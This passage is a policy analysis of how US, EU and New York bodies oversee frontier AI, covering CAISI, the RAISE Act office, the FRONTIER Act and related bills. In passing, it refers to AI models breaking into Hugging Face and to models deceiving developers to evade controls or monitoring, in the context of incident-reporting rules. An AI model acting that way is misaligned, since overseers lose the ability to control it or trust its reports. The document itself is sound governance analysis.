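Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns but resigned in July after three months. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that the administration hadn't explained why. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over temporarily, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

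Accounts of what the staff were doing in the meantime also differ. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and co-author of the 2025 paper on regulating AI companies instead of models, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Anthropic's newest models and couldn't communicate with other agencies. Transformer's two sources, who were familiar with CAISI's role, said in July that it was continuing its testing and research as usual. Both accounts could be right if the order was temporary or covered only some of the work. Ball was repeating reports and Transformer's sources are anonymous, so the stop-work order is less certain than the other changes.

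There is better evidence for the restrictions on publishing. In May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Commerce Department removed the details from its website the same month without explanation. CAISI's June halt to public reports was a pause while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

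Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, pointing out that its reports had exposed security flaws in Chinese models. CAISI and the British institute did publish a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July. But in August Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, though it was supposed to study both under Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan.

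### The June order and the held-back releases

Trump signed the executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and a voluntary arrangement for the government to get early access to models. The director of the NSA would use the test results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary arrangement, developers would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government would help to choose the partners.

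The order ruled out using any of this to create a mandatory licence. It gave NIST, and so CAISI, only a consulting role. The Brennan Center objected in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that CISA had lost a third of its staff under Trump, that the Treasury lacked the expertise to lead, and that nobody had settled what would happen if testers and a developer still disagreed after 30 days. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order also provided no new money, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

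Ten days later, before any of this had been set up, Lutnick used a different law. On June 12 he wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Another American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

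Lutnick relied on export control law, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before sensitive technology reaches foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why lawyers found this surprising. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying code or technology, isn't an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggested it didn't already have that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the letter.

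On June 26 Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5. The same day OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic on June 30, after the company agreed, among other things, to proactively find and address security risks, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported. Fable 5 came back on July 1 and GPT-5.6 went on general release on July 9.

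CAISI had little to do with this. Fall's office seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and he attended technical meetings afterwards. But Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people with influence over the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and David Sacks, an investor who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March.

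Ball called the result a "de facto" licensing regime. The process was voluntary, but after June 12 every developer knew that the government could take a model off the market overnight, so OpenAI could not easily refuse the request. A developer that wanted to comply couldn't find out how because, Ball argued, the administration didn't know what would satisfy it. He expected the government to say "no" to every general release until it had a standard.

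That prediction proved wrong within about two weeks, when both companies released their models before the government had finished any standard. The rest of his argument holds up better. The companies got permission by negotiating with senior officials, and a smaller developer without that access would have had no published test to pass instead. Delay is also expensive because, as Ball points out, developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period is six months, Fable 5's 19 days offline used up about a tenth of it.

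Ball thought the security concerns were serious and had warned about them while in government. Mayer Brown's lawyers also accepted that public evidence supported the department's worry about foreign intelligence services, though they thought a worldwide ban on every foreigner was unprecedented.

The US administration showed the voluntary framework to companies on August 4 and said it wouldn't publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported some of its contents, citing people who knew about the briefing. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but a source said officials hadn't clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A mix of officials would run the reviews instead of a single agency. The framework seems to leave out open-weight models,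 which anyone can download and run, although these include the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy makes sense for the tests themselves, because a developer could train a model to pass published tests and an attacker might learn something from the questions, but it's much harder to justify for the definition of which models must be tested.

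### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Less than a week earlier, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to adopt safety controls and outside audits.

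Trump gave the group a dual mandate to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests. These goals can conflict, but Clayton says they are the same, because falling behind foreign adversaries would itself increase the risks. That may be true of some military risks, but it doesn't help with a model that is dangerous to the country that builds it first, because by Clayton's argument any delay to fix the model is also a danger.

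The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biological risks and "model control and accountability". The last topic returns to a subject that CAISI's instructions left out in 2025. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about hacks and other failures. The leaders told companies that they wouldn't tolerate late reports, but no new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting.

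Under the charter, industry remains the main manager of AI risk, and the task force recommends ways to respond better under existing law, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The president can extend the task force's work or hand its functions to an agency, and CAISI would be an obvious candidate. Like CAISI, the task force was not created by statute. State attorneys general, regulators and private plaintiffs are meanwhile continuing their own investigations and lawsuits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

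### The EU AI Office: legal powers and a second job

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office by its own decision in early 2024, months before the AI Act became law. The office is part of the Commission's digital policy department and is not a separate legal entity. The Commission has sole power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, and does so through the office. A future Commission could reorganise or rename the office, but it would still have to enforce the rules unless the Parliament and the member states changed the law.

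The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, examine the model itself, order the developer to fix it, and restrict or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion.

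In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act, whereas an American developer that declines the voluntary American review has, at least on paper, no federal testing duty.

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2, 2026, and four months is too short to show much. The Commission opened a case against the social network X under its online platforms law in December 2023 and imposed a fine in December 2025. If an AI Act case took as long, even one opened on the first possible day wouldn't produce a fine until the summer of 2028, when the model in question would probably be several generations old.

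The AI Office also promotes AI. It supports European start-ups, research and the use of AI in industry and public services. It had about 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom work on the safety of general-purpose models. Its money comes from the EU budget, not from the companies. The Parliament and the member states vote on that budget each year within limits they set for seven years at a time, and the current period ends in 2027. These limits give the office a little more notice of cuts than CAISI gets. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument applies directly to this dual mandate, since the office can count the start-ups it has helped but not the accidents it has prevented.

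### Quick to start, quick to change

The main argument for founding a body by ministerial decision is speed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, in a draft without rules for general-purpose models, and could not enforce such rules until more than five years later. Britain and the United States had testers at work long before then. If lawmakers had written a list of tests into a statute in 2021, most of those tests would be useless now.

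Informality may also help testers get access, because a developer might be more open about an unfinished model with a tester who has no power to punish the company than with an inspector. But the tester sees only what the developer chooses to show and, in the British case, only what the American government allows.

Hiring is a weaker argument. CAISI did attract people like Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, but a legislature can write flexible pay into a statute, as Congress did for the NRC. Transformer argued that a statute would make CAISI more attractive to recruits because they could expect it to last. Researchers might well agree, since one director left within days and the next within months.

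The British and American bodies have nearly the same legal form but very different histories. The British institute has operated under three prime ministers from two parties, kept a large budget and changed focus once. In about a year, a single administration changed CAISI's purpose, leadership and right to publish. Both bodies have survived without a statute, but the lack of one left CAISI unprotected once the White House lost interest in its advice.

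A statute isn't enough either, as the June 12 letter showed. Lutnick claimed authority under an act of Congress, and the trouble was how he used it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a comparison of six ways of governing AI, uses a standard definition of accountability, under which someone must be able to see what a company does, make it justify itself before a competent body, and impose consequences. When companies cooperate, the British institute can see what they do. The AI Office has all three powers on paper. Lutnick imposed consequences before there was any settled forum for examining what the company did or hearing its justification.

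A short statute could fix the worst of CAISI's problems without making testing rigid. It could give the director a fixed term, require the centre to publish its findings with dangerous details removed, and require officials to respond in writing before they block or approve a model. It could leave the choice of tests and most agreements with developers to the staff, who can change them as the models change.

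## New York's office for frontier AI, paid for by the developers

Unlike CAISI, New York's AI safety office is set up by statute and has a charge on the largest developers to cover its costs. But its powers are modest, mainly because the governor and the legislature rewrote the law before it took effect.

The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to change it. She said the law built on California's and would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*. The amendment dates from March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley. It repealed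 the original article and replaced it with one that has no ban on risky releases and whose largest fines are a tenth of the old ones.

### Which companies and which harms

The amended text, as published by the New York State Senate, applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, so having no office in the state doesn't exempt a Californian company. A frontier developer (one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations) counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The original bill defined large developers based on computing instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

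The revenue test works badly for a company in trouble. Suppose a developer has $600 million in revenue in 2027 and, as its customers leave, $400 million in 2028. In 2029 it no longer counts as large, so it can stop publishing a safety framework and stop paying for the office, although it still holds the same models and probably has fewer people guarding them.

A sale could leave a bigger gap. The act defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to, so a firm that bought a bankrupt developer's model and only ran it seems to fall outside the act. Lawmakers may not have intended this, because they required a new registration whenever a model changes hands. The office could try to settle this by regulation.

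The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers only large single incidents, and it excludes a model's output if the same information is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which leaves out most military uses, and falls in the value of shares. A model that caused a $50 billion fall in the stock market and no other damage would therefore not meet the definition.

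Developers must report "critical safety incidents", but the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a loss of control counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If foreign spies stole a developer's best model, the developer might therefore have nothing to report to New York until somebody was hurt.

Deception by a model is reportable even if nobody is injured, but only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, did so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It isn't clear that OpenAI would have had to report its models' 2026 break-in at Hugging Face under this wording.

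### What developers must publish and report

| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | By the time of release |
| Report critical safety incidents to the office | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | From January 1, 2027, with a review every year |
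| Publish summaries of risk assessments for a new model | Large developers | By the time of release |
| Send the office confidential summaries of risks from using models internally | Large developers | Every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule |
| Register, naming owners and contacts | Large developers | By January 1, 2027, then at least every two years |
| Pay a share of the office's costs | Large developers | When the department bills them |

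The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so it can't wait for its own investigation to end. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

A large developer's framework must explain how it sets danger thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The developer still chooses the thresholds. It breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, so promising more increases its legal risk, which presumably encourages it to promise less. But the act also requires the developer to publish a justification for any material change within thirty days, which should make it embarrassing to weaken a strong framework, though it doesn't address one that was weak from the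 start.

Much of what the office learns will stay private, because incident reports and the quarterly summaries are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. From 2028 the office must publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents, but so few developers could be responsible for an incident that it will be hard to give useful detail without revealing which one was involved.

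### The office and the attorney general

The act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's regulator of banks and insurers, to implement this one article. Hochul calls the office DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, a name that doesn't appear in the act. When she announced DIGIT in January 2026, it was to oversee the state's AI and digital technology laws in general, National Law Review reported. Her office still describes it as a central body for digital safety that will begin with frontier developers, and says it also aims to protect New York's position as a state that invests in innovation, according to EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*.

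The statutory office has a narrow mandate, but the body that carries out its work has a wider one, which a governor can enlarge without a vote. If DIGIT's staff also take on children's apps and data brokers, they will have to divide their time between frontier AI and problems that produce many more complaints.

DIGIT's first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, its deputy director for the RAISE Act. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, describes him as a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. WRFA reported that DFS staff who know cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and that Hochul promised more full-time hires within months, without giving a number. The office reports to the DFS superintendent, whom the governor can replace.

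The office's most useful power may be writing regulations. It can add reporting and publication requirements that help safety and transparency, so it could probably require developers to report stolen weights even when nobody has been hurt. It can also accept a federal reporting rule in place of New York's if the federal rule is at least as strict. But the act doesn't give the office the power to approve models before release, order developers to fix them, inspect developers, or test their models.

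The office's own penalties are small. After a hearing, it can fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration, or $365,000 a year, plus an amount equal to any unpaid assessment. The act also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has registered and paid its share, but a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would enforce registration, according to The Paypers.

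Larger fines require a lawsuit by the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU's AI Act allows far larger fines, so New York's matter mostly for the publicity they bring. The clause on fines covers only large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents. Private citizens can't sue under the act, but they keep any rights they have under other laws.

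Giving enforcement to the attorney general protects it from interference by the governor. New Yorkers elect the attorney general separately, so a governor who lost interest in AI safety, or who wanted to attract an AI company to the state, couldn't order the lawsuits to stop. Letitia James, the current attorney general, set up a unit on November 17, 2026, to lead enforcement of the act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit also covers scams, privacy and online safety, and in late November James was still recruiting lawyers for it, as Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) noted.

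The attorney general will depend for much of the evidence, however, on DIGIT, which the act only tells to "consider" passing incident reports on. Employees are another source, and James has opened a confidential portal for AI workers who know of dangerous or illegal conduct, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. The earlier text banned retaliation against such workers, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The amended article has no such clause, so workers must rely on New York's general whistleblower law.

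### Why a financial regulator?

According to GRC Report, Kaitlin Asrow, the acting superintendent, argued that DFS already had experience balancing innovation with safeguards. Jones Walker pointed to its reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement. The department has also built a specialist team for cryptocurrency, then an unfamiliar technology. It wrote its own licensing rules for cryptocurrency companies in 2015 and later gained the power to charge them for their supervision. It also has contacts in other states. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that a platform financial regulators already use could carry confidential AI incident reports between states.

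These are good reasons for having DFS handle billing and keep documents secure, but weaker reasons for expecting it to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. DFS learned to supervise banks partly by sending examiners into them, and the RAISE Act gives it no equivalent right to inspect AI companies.

The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) also has many other jobs. In testimony to the legislature, it listed new bank branches in underserved areas and more than $134 million in restitution to consumers among its achievements. Under state law, it must help the financial industry grow as well. DFS has no duty to promote AI developers, so it doesn't have the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict, but a superintendent dealing with a failing insurer may not have much time for a quarterly summary of AI risks.

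### Testers at Binghamton

New York has put technical testing in a separate body, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which Hochul launched on November 10, 2026. More than 80 scientists will take part from their home institutions, using the state's shared research computers. The center's interim directors are Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reported that the researchers will examine, among other things, whether people can manipulate AI systems into producing dangerous results. They will also help DIGIT review the developers' frameworks.

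The center started with $55 million. Donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, gave $30 million, and the state supplied the other $25 million, according to Governor Hochul's office (2026). None of it comes from the assessment on developers, so the scientists who test the models don't depend on funding from the companies that make them. But the money will run out, and spread over ten years it comes to $5.5 million a year, a little over half of CAISI's appropriation. The state has promised some further support.

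Access is a more immediate problem. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* pointed out that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly. Its researchers can test a released model much as any customer could, but they can't examine an unreleased one unless the developer agrees. The developer may prefer to work with CAISI or the British institute, which have more experience.

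### Dividing the bill

The act requires DFS to recover all direct and indirect costs of administering the law from large frontier developers "in pro rata shares", but doesn't specify the basis for those shares. DFS could split the costs equally or by revenue, and the choice matters when a company fails.

Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and five developers pay for it. Developer A, the largest, then fails. The figures are invented.

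| Developer | Revenue | Equal shares | Equal shares after A fails | Shares by revenue | Shares by revenue after A fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40bn | $2m | – | $4m | – |
| B | $30bn | $2m | $2.5m | $3m | $5m |
| C | $20bn | $2m | $2.5m | $2m | $3.33m |
| D | $8bn | $2m | $2.5m | $0.8m | $1.33m |
| E | $2bn | $2m | $2.5m | $0.2m | $0.33m |

If the failed company was paying a fraction s of the total, each survivor's bill is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). The survivors pay 25 percent more with equal shares, where s is 0.2, and 67 percent more with shares by revenue, where s is 0.4. If E fails instead, the revenue method adds only about 2 percent to the other bills. Charging by revenue is fairer to small companies, but it makes the office depend more on the biggest one.

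The survivors could easily afford this. Developer B's $5 million is less than 0.02 percent of its revenue. A shortage is more likely to come from timing. If A fails after DFS sends out the year's bills but before A pays, the office will be short $2 million or $4 million until DFS can collect it from the others, and the act provides no reserve or other backstop. The office's costs may also rise at the same time, because somebody has to find out who still has access to A's models. If that work added $3 million, equal shares would rise to $3.25 million each, 63 percent more than before A failed.

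Making the charge compulsory reduces the danger of depending on five payers, because no developer can offer to pay in exchange for a gentler rule. A developer could leave only by withdrawing its models from New York. The companies' better option is to lobby in Albany, the state capital, where five firms can organise more easily than thousands of banks. Under the state constitution, an agency can spend money only if the legislature has appropriated it, even when the money came from the industry. The office therefore lacks the protected funding that made the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau a political target. Because developers pay for the office, legislators can't argue that taxpayers can't afford it, but they can still decide that it should do less.

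### California and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, created no dedicated regulator. Developers have 15 days to report incidents to the governor's emergency services office, compared with three days in New York. They report through a portal that the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, unlike New York's amended act, but it doesn't charge developers an assessment, so taxpayers pay for the work. The law firm Davis Polk, comparing the two laws, noted that New York's also lets the state add requirements by regulation, unlike California's.

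California had considered something closer to DIGIT. Early drafts of SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have created a Frontier Model Division that could charge developers fees. Lawmakers removed the division that August, leaving a smaller board inside an existing agency, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, resembles the other two laws but also requires independent audits of large frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so, with annual audits starting in 2028. An auditor with access to a company's internal operations could find out whether its staff follow the published framework, which DIGIT has no right to do. Congress could displace all three laws, as the White House wants.

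The small number of developers is also a problem in Illinois if they choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do for financial audits. An audit firm with five possible clients won't want a reputation for giving failing audits. It would also stop work when a bankrupt client stopped paying, whereas DIGIT could charge that client's share to the other four developers.

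## The FRONTIER Act and other plans for a US federal regulator

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would replace much of the New York, California and Illinois laws with one federal system. The bill, whose full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model. It would give most of the daily work to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but it makes almost no provision for that official's office.

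### Three sizes of developer

Every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Under Secretary about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Unlike in New York, theft of a model's weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. Loss of control would too, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

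Heavier duties depend on a company's finances over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It must register, publish a safety framework, and pay an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the framework is good enough.

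The three-year window would work better for a company in decline than New York's one-year revenue test. A developer whose revenue fell from $600 million in 2027 to $400 million in 2028 would still count as large in 2029 if it had spent $1 billion on AI over the three years.

The spending test is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended, but a company must meet both conditions. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out that a company could spend far more than $10 billion on research before selling anything and never count as very large. It wouldn't count as large either, so nobody would audit it. He would require only one of the two conditions.

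The Under Secretary could raise any of these thresholds by regulation but couldn't lower them. This is odd, because the Under Secretary must consider progress in algorithms, which lets developers reach the same ability with less computing. Suppose training a model takes 4 × 10^26 operations today and better methods halve that every year. In three years a developer could train an equally capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations and have no obligations under the bill. King wants the Under Secretary to be able to move the threshold in both directions, and would also cover models that score high enough on tests of dangerous abilities.

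### Licensed verifiers and what they would check

An organization that wanted to become an IVO would send the Under Secretary a plan of its methods. The Under Secretary could license it only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Once a developer hired it, the IVO would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months.

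The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO how it would respond to any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether the response was enough. The bill itself doesn't require the developer to carry out the recommendations, though the Under Secretary's regulations could in some circumstances. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

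The IVO must judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk, an unusual standard for a safety law. The NRC, by contrast, may judge a reactor only on public health and safety.

Suppose a model will bring $300 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes easily. A $1 billion precaution that halved the risk would reduce the expected loss by $50 billion, but on a literal reading the developer wouldn't have to take it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The Under Secretary could perhaps correct this by setting minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments. That may be the office's most valuable power, since New York lets developers choose their own danger thresholds.

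King traces the idea of licensed verifiers to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. He expects competition to reward good verifiers, because developers will avoid slow, incompetent or expensive ones. But developers could avoid strict verifiers for the same reasons, a weakness that Illinois's audits share.

The licensing rules create the opposite incentive. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored, so it has good reason to put its criticisms in writing. Losing the licence would be the main risk it faces, because the bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The system therefore needs an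 Under Secretary with enough expert staff to notice bad work and revoke licences.

### An office created in a definition

The bill creates the Under Secretary's post only in its list of definitions, with the words "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". Critics have objected that this gives one of the most important jobs in AI regulation almost no statutory basis, and the text supports their objection.

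The bill authorizes no money. The Under Secretary could charge large developers for the cost of keeping the register, but not for licensing IVOs, reading incident reports or writing rules. If the office cost $20 million a year and the register accounted for $500,000 of that, ten registered developers would pay $50,000 each. The other $19.5 million would have to come from the Commerce Department's appropriation. In New York, the largest developers must pay the whole cost of their regulator.

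The office would have no special rules on hiring or pay, although it would compete with AI companies for staff. The Under Secretary would have no fixed term and, unlike the department's other under secretaries, wouldn't need Senate confirmation. That would let the office start quickly, but a secretary could dismiss the Under Secretary just as quickly, or give the title to someone who already had another job. CAISI lost two directors in 2026, so such turnover is a realistic concern. A fixed term might not have helped much, because the Supreme Court cut back Congress's power to protect agency officials from dismissal in June 2026.

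The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue three sets of regulations after public consultation: minimum requirements for frameworks, rules for licensing IVOs, and criteria for which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger new duties. If the secretary took two months to appoint someone, four months would remain to hire staff and write rules for a verification industry that barely exists. The NRC has more than 2,000 staff and still missed the president's deadline for proposing its new rules.

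Developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year even if the regulations were late, but they would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one. The bill sets no deadline for that licence, so a secretary could postpone the strictest part of the law indefinitely by leaving the Under Secretary's post empty.

State attorneys general could sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million a day, which would be a useful safeguard if federal enforcement weakened. But they would first have to opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary is allowed but not required to write. The US attorney general could also pause a state's lawsuit by suing the same developer over the same violations.

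Rep. Lori Trahan's office, in *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as "narrow". The bill gives the Under Secretary no general power to write safety rules, inspect developers or approve models before release.

### The June draft had the money

In early June, Obernolte and Trahan had published a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have established CAISI by statute, made it responsible for licensing IVOs, and authorized $100 million a year for it for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money each year.

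The fees mattered more because CAISI could have charged IVOs and large developers up to the full cost of its work and spent the money without a further vote, which makes it protected funding. If Congress had appropriated nothing, CAISI could have tried to cover the shortfall from fees, though this would have been slow because the director had to set them by regulation.

CAISI could also have paid technical experts as much as the vice president earns. But its mandate would have been very wide. The draft listed 27 duties, including drawing up a list of occupations for AI training and studying how government could use AI against fraud. One of the center's purposes was to "accelerate the secure innovation and adoption" of AI. This gave it a dual mandate, to promote AI and to make it safe, and results would have been much easier to count for promotion than for safety.

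The July bill dropped the promotional duties, the money, and the draft's protection for employees who report violations. Under the draft, a worker who suffered retaliation could have got the job back with double the lost pay, according to *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from Trahan's office.

The House Science Committee's text, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would establish CAISI in statute without adding any regulation. The center would stay inside NIST, become the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and test models under voluntary agreements. Its director could publish the results but wouldn't have to, and would have no fixed term. Governments couldn't use information from a developer to regulate that developer.

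| | Great American AI Act draft | House Science Committee text | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | CAISI | CAISI, renamed | A new Under Secretary |
| Yearly sum authorized | $100m, 2027–2029 | $20m, 2027–2032 | None |
| Fees from industry | Up to the full cost | None | For the register only |
| Special expert hires | No limit | 15 at most | None |
| Power to regulate | Yes | No | Yes, but narrow |
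| Body expires | After 3 years | After 5 years | No expiry date |

The expiry dates would matter in a crisis. If Congress must renew a center after three years, opponents could close it by letting it expire, but they would need to pass a new law to abolish the Under Secretary's post. The FRONTIER Act protects the post's existence better than either alternative, but it doesn't protect the post's ability to act.

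### Why supporters prefer the smaller bill

King argues that Congress shouldn't write today's technical standards into law, because they would soon be out of date. If outside specialists do the detailed work, the government can set licensing criteria and intervene only in an emergency. He would keep CAISI out of regulation and separately give it more money, so it could supply test methods for everyone else.

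An office that supervises a few verifiers needs fewer people than one that inspects every developer, but it still needs people who understand the models about as well as the verifiers do to judge whether "every element" of a verifier's plan is adequate. The bill lets the Under Secretary consult expert panels but doesn't mention CAISI, which already employs such people.

The political argument is stronger. Each part of the June draft drew opponents, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI. King reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the June draft "net-negative as written", called its successor "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced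 AI* (2026) reports that the bill began with five cosponsors from both parties, one of whom stressed that it covers only a handful of companies. Supporters hope Congress will add money later, but CAISI's flat budget suggests it might not.

Some people outside Congress would license the developers themselves. In *A Narrow Path* (2024), ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, proposed requiring companies to get a licence before training models above a set size. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate subcommittee in 2023 creating an agency that would license the most capable systems and take licences away from companies that broke its safety standards.

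A licensing body would control entry to the market, as the Food and Drug Administration does for drugs. Application fees could fund it, as fees from reactor companies partly fund the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But in a slump, developers might stop training new models while still running old ones. A body funded only by application fees would then lose its income but still have most of its work to do, so it would also need to charge existing licence holders each year.

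### The power to suspend a model

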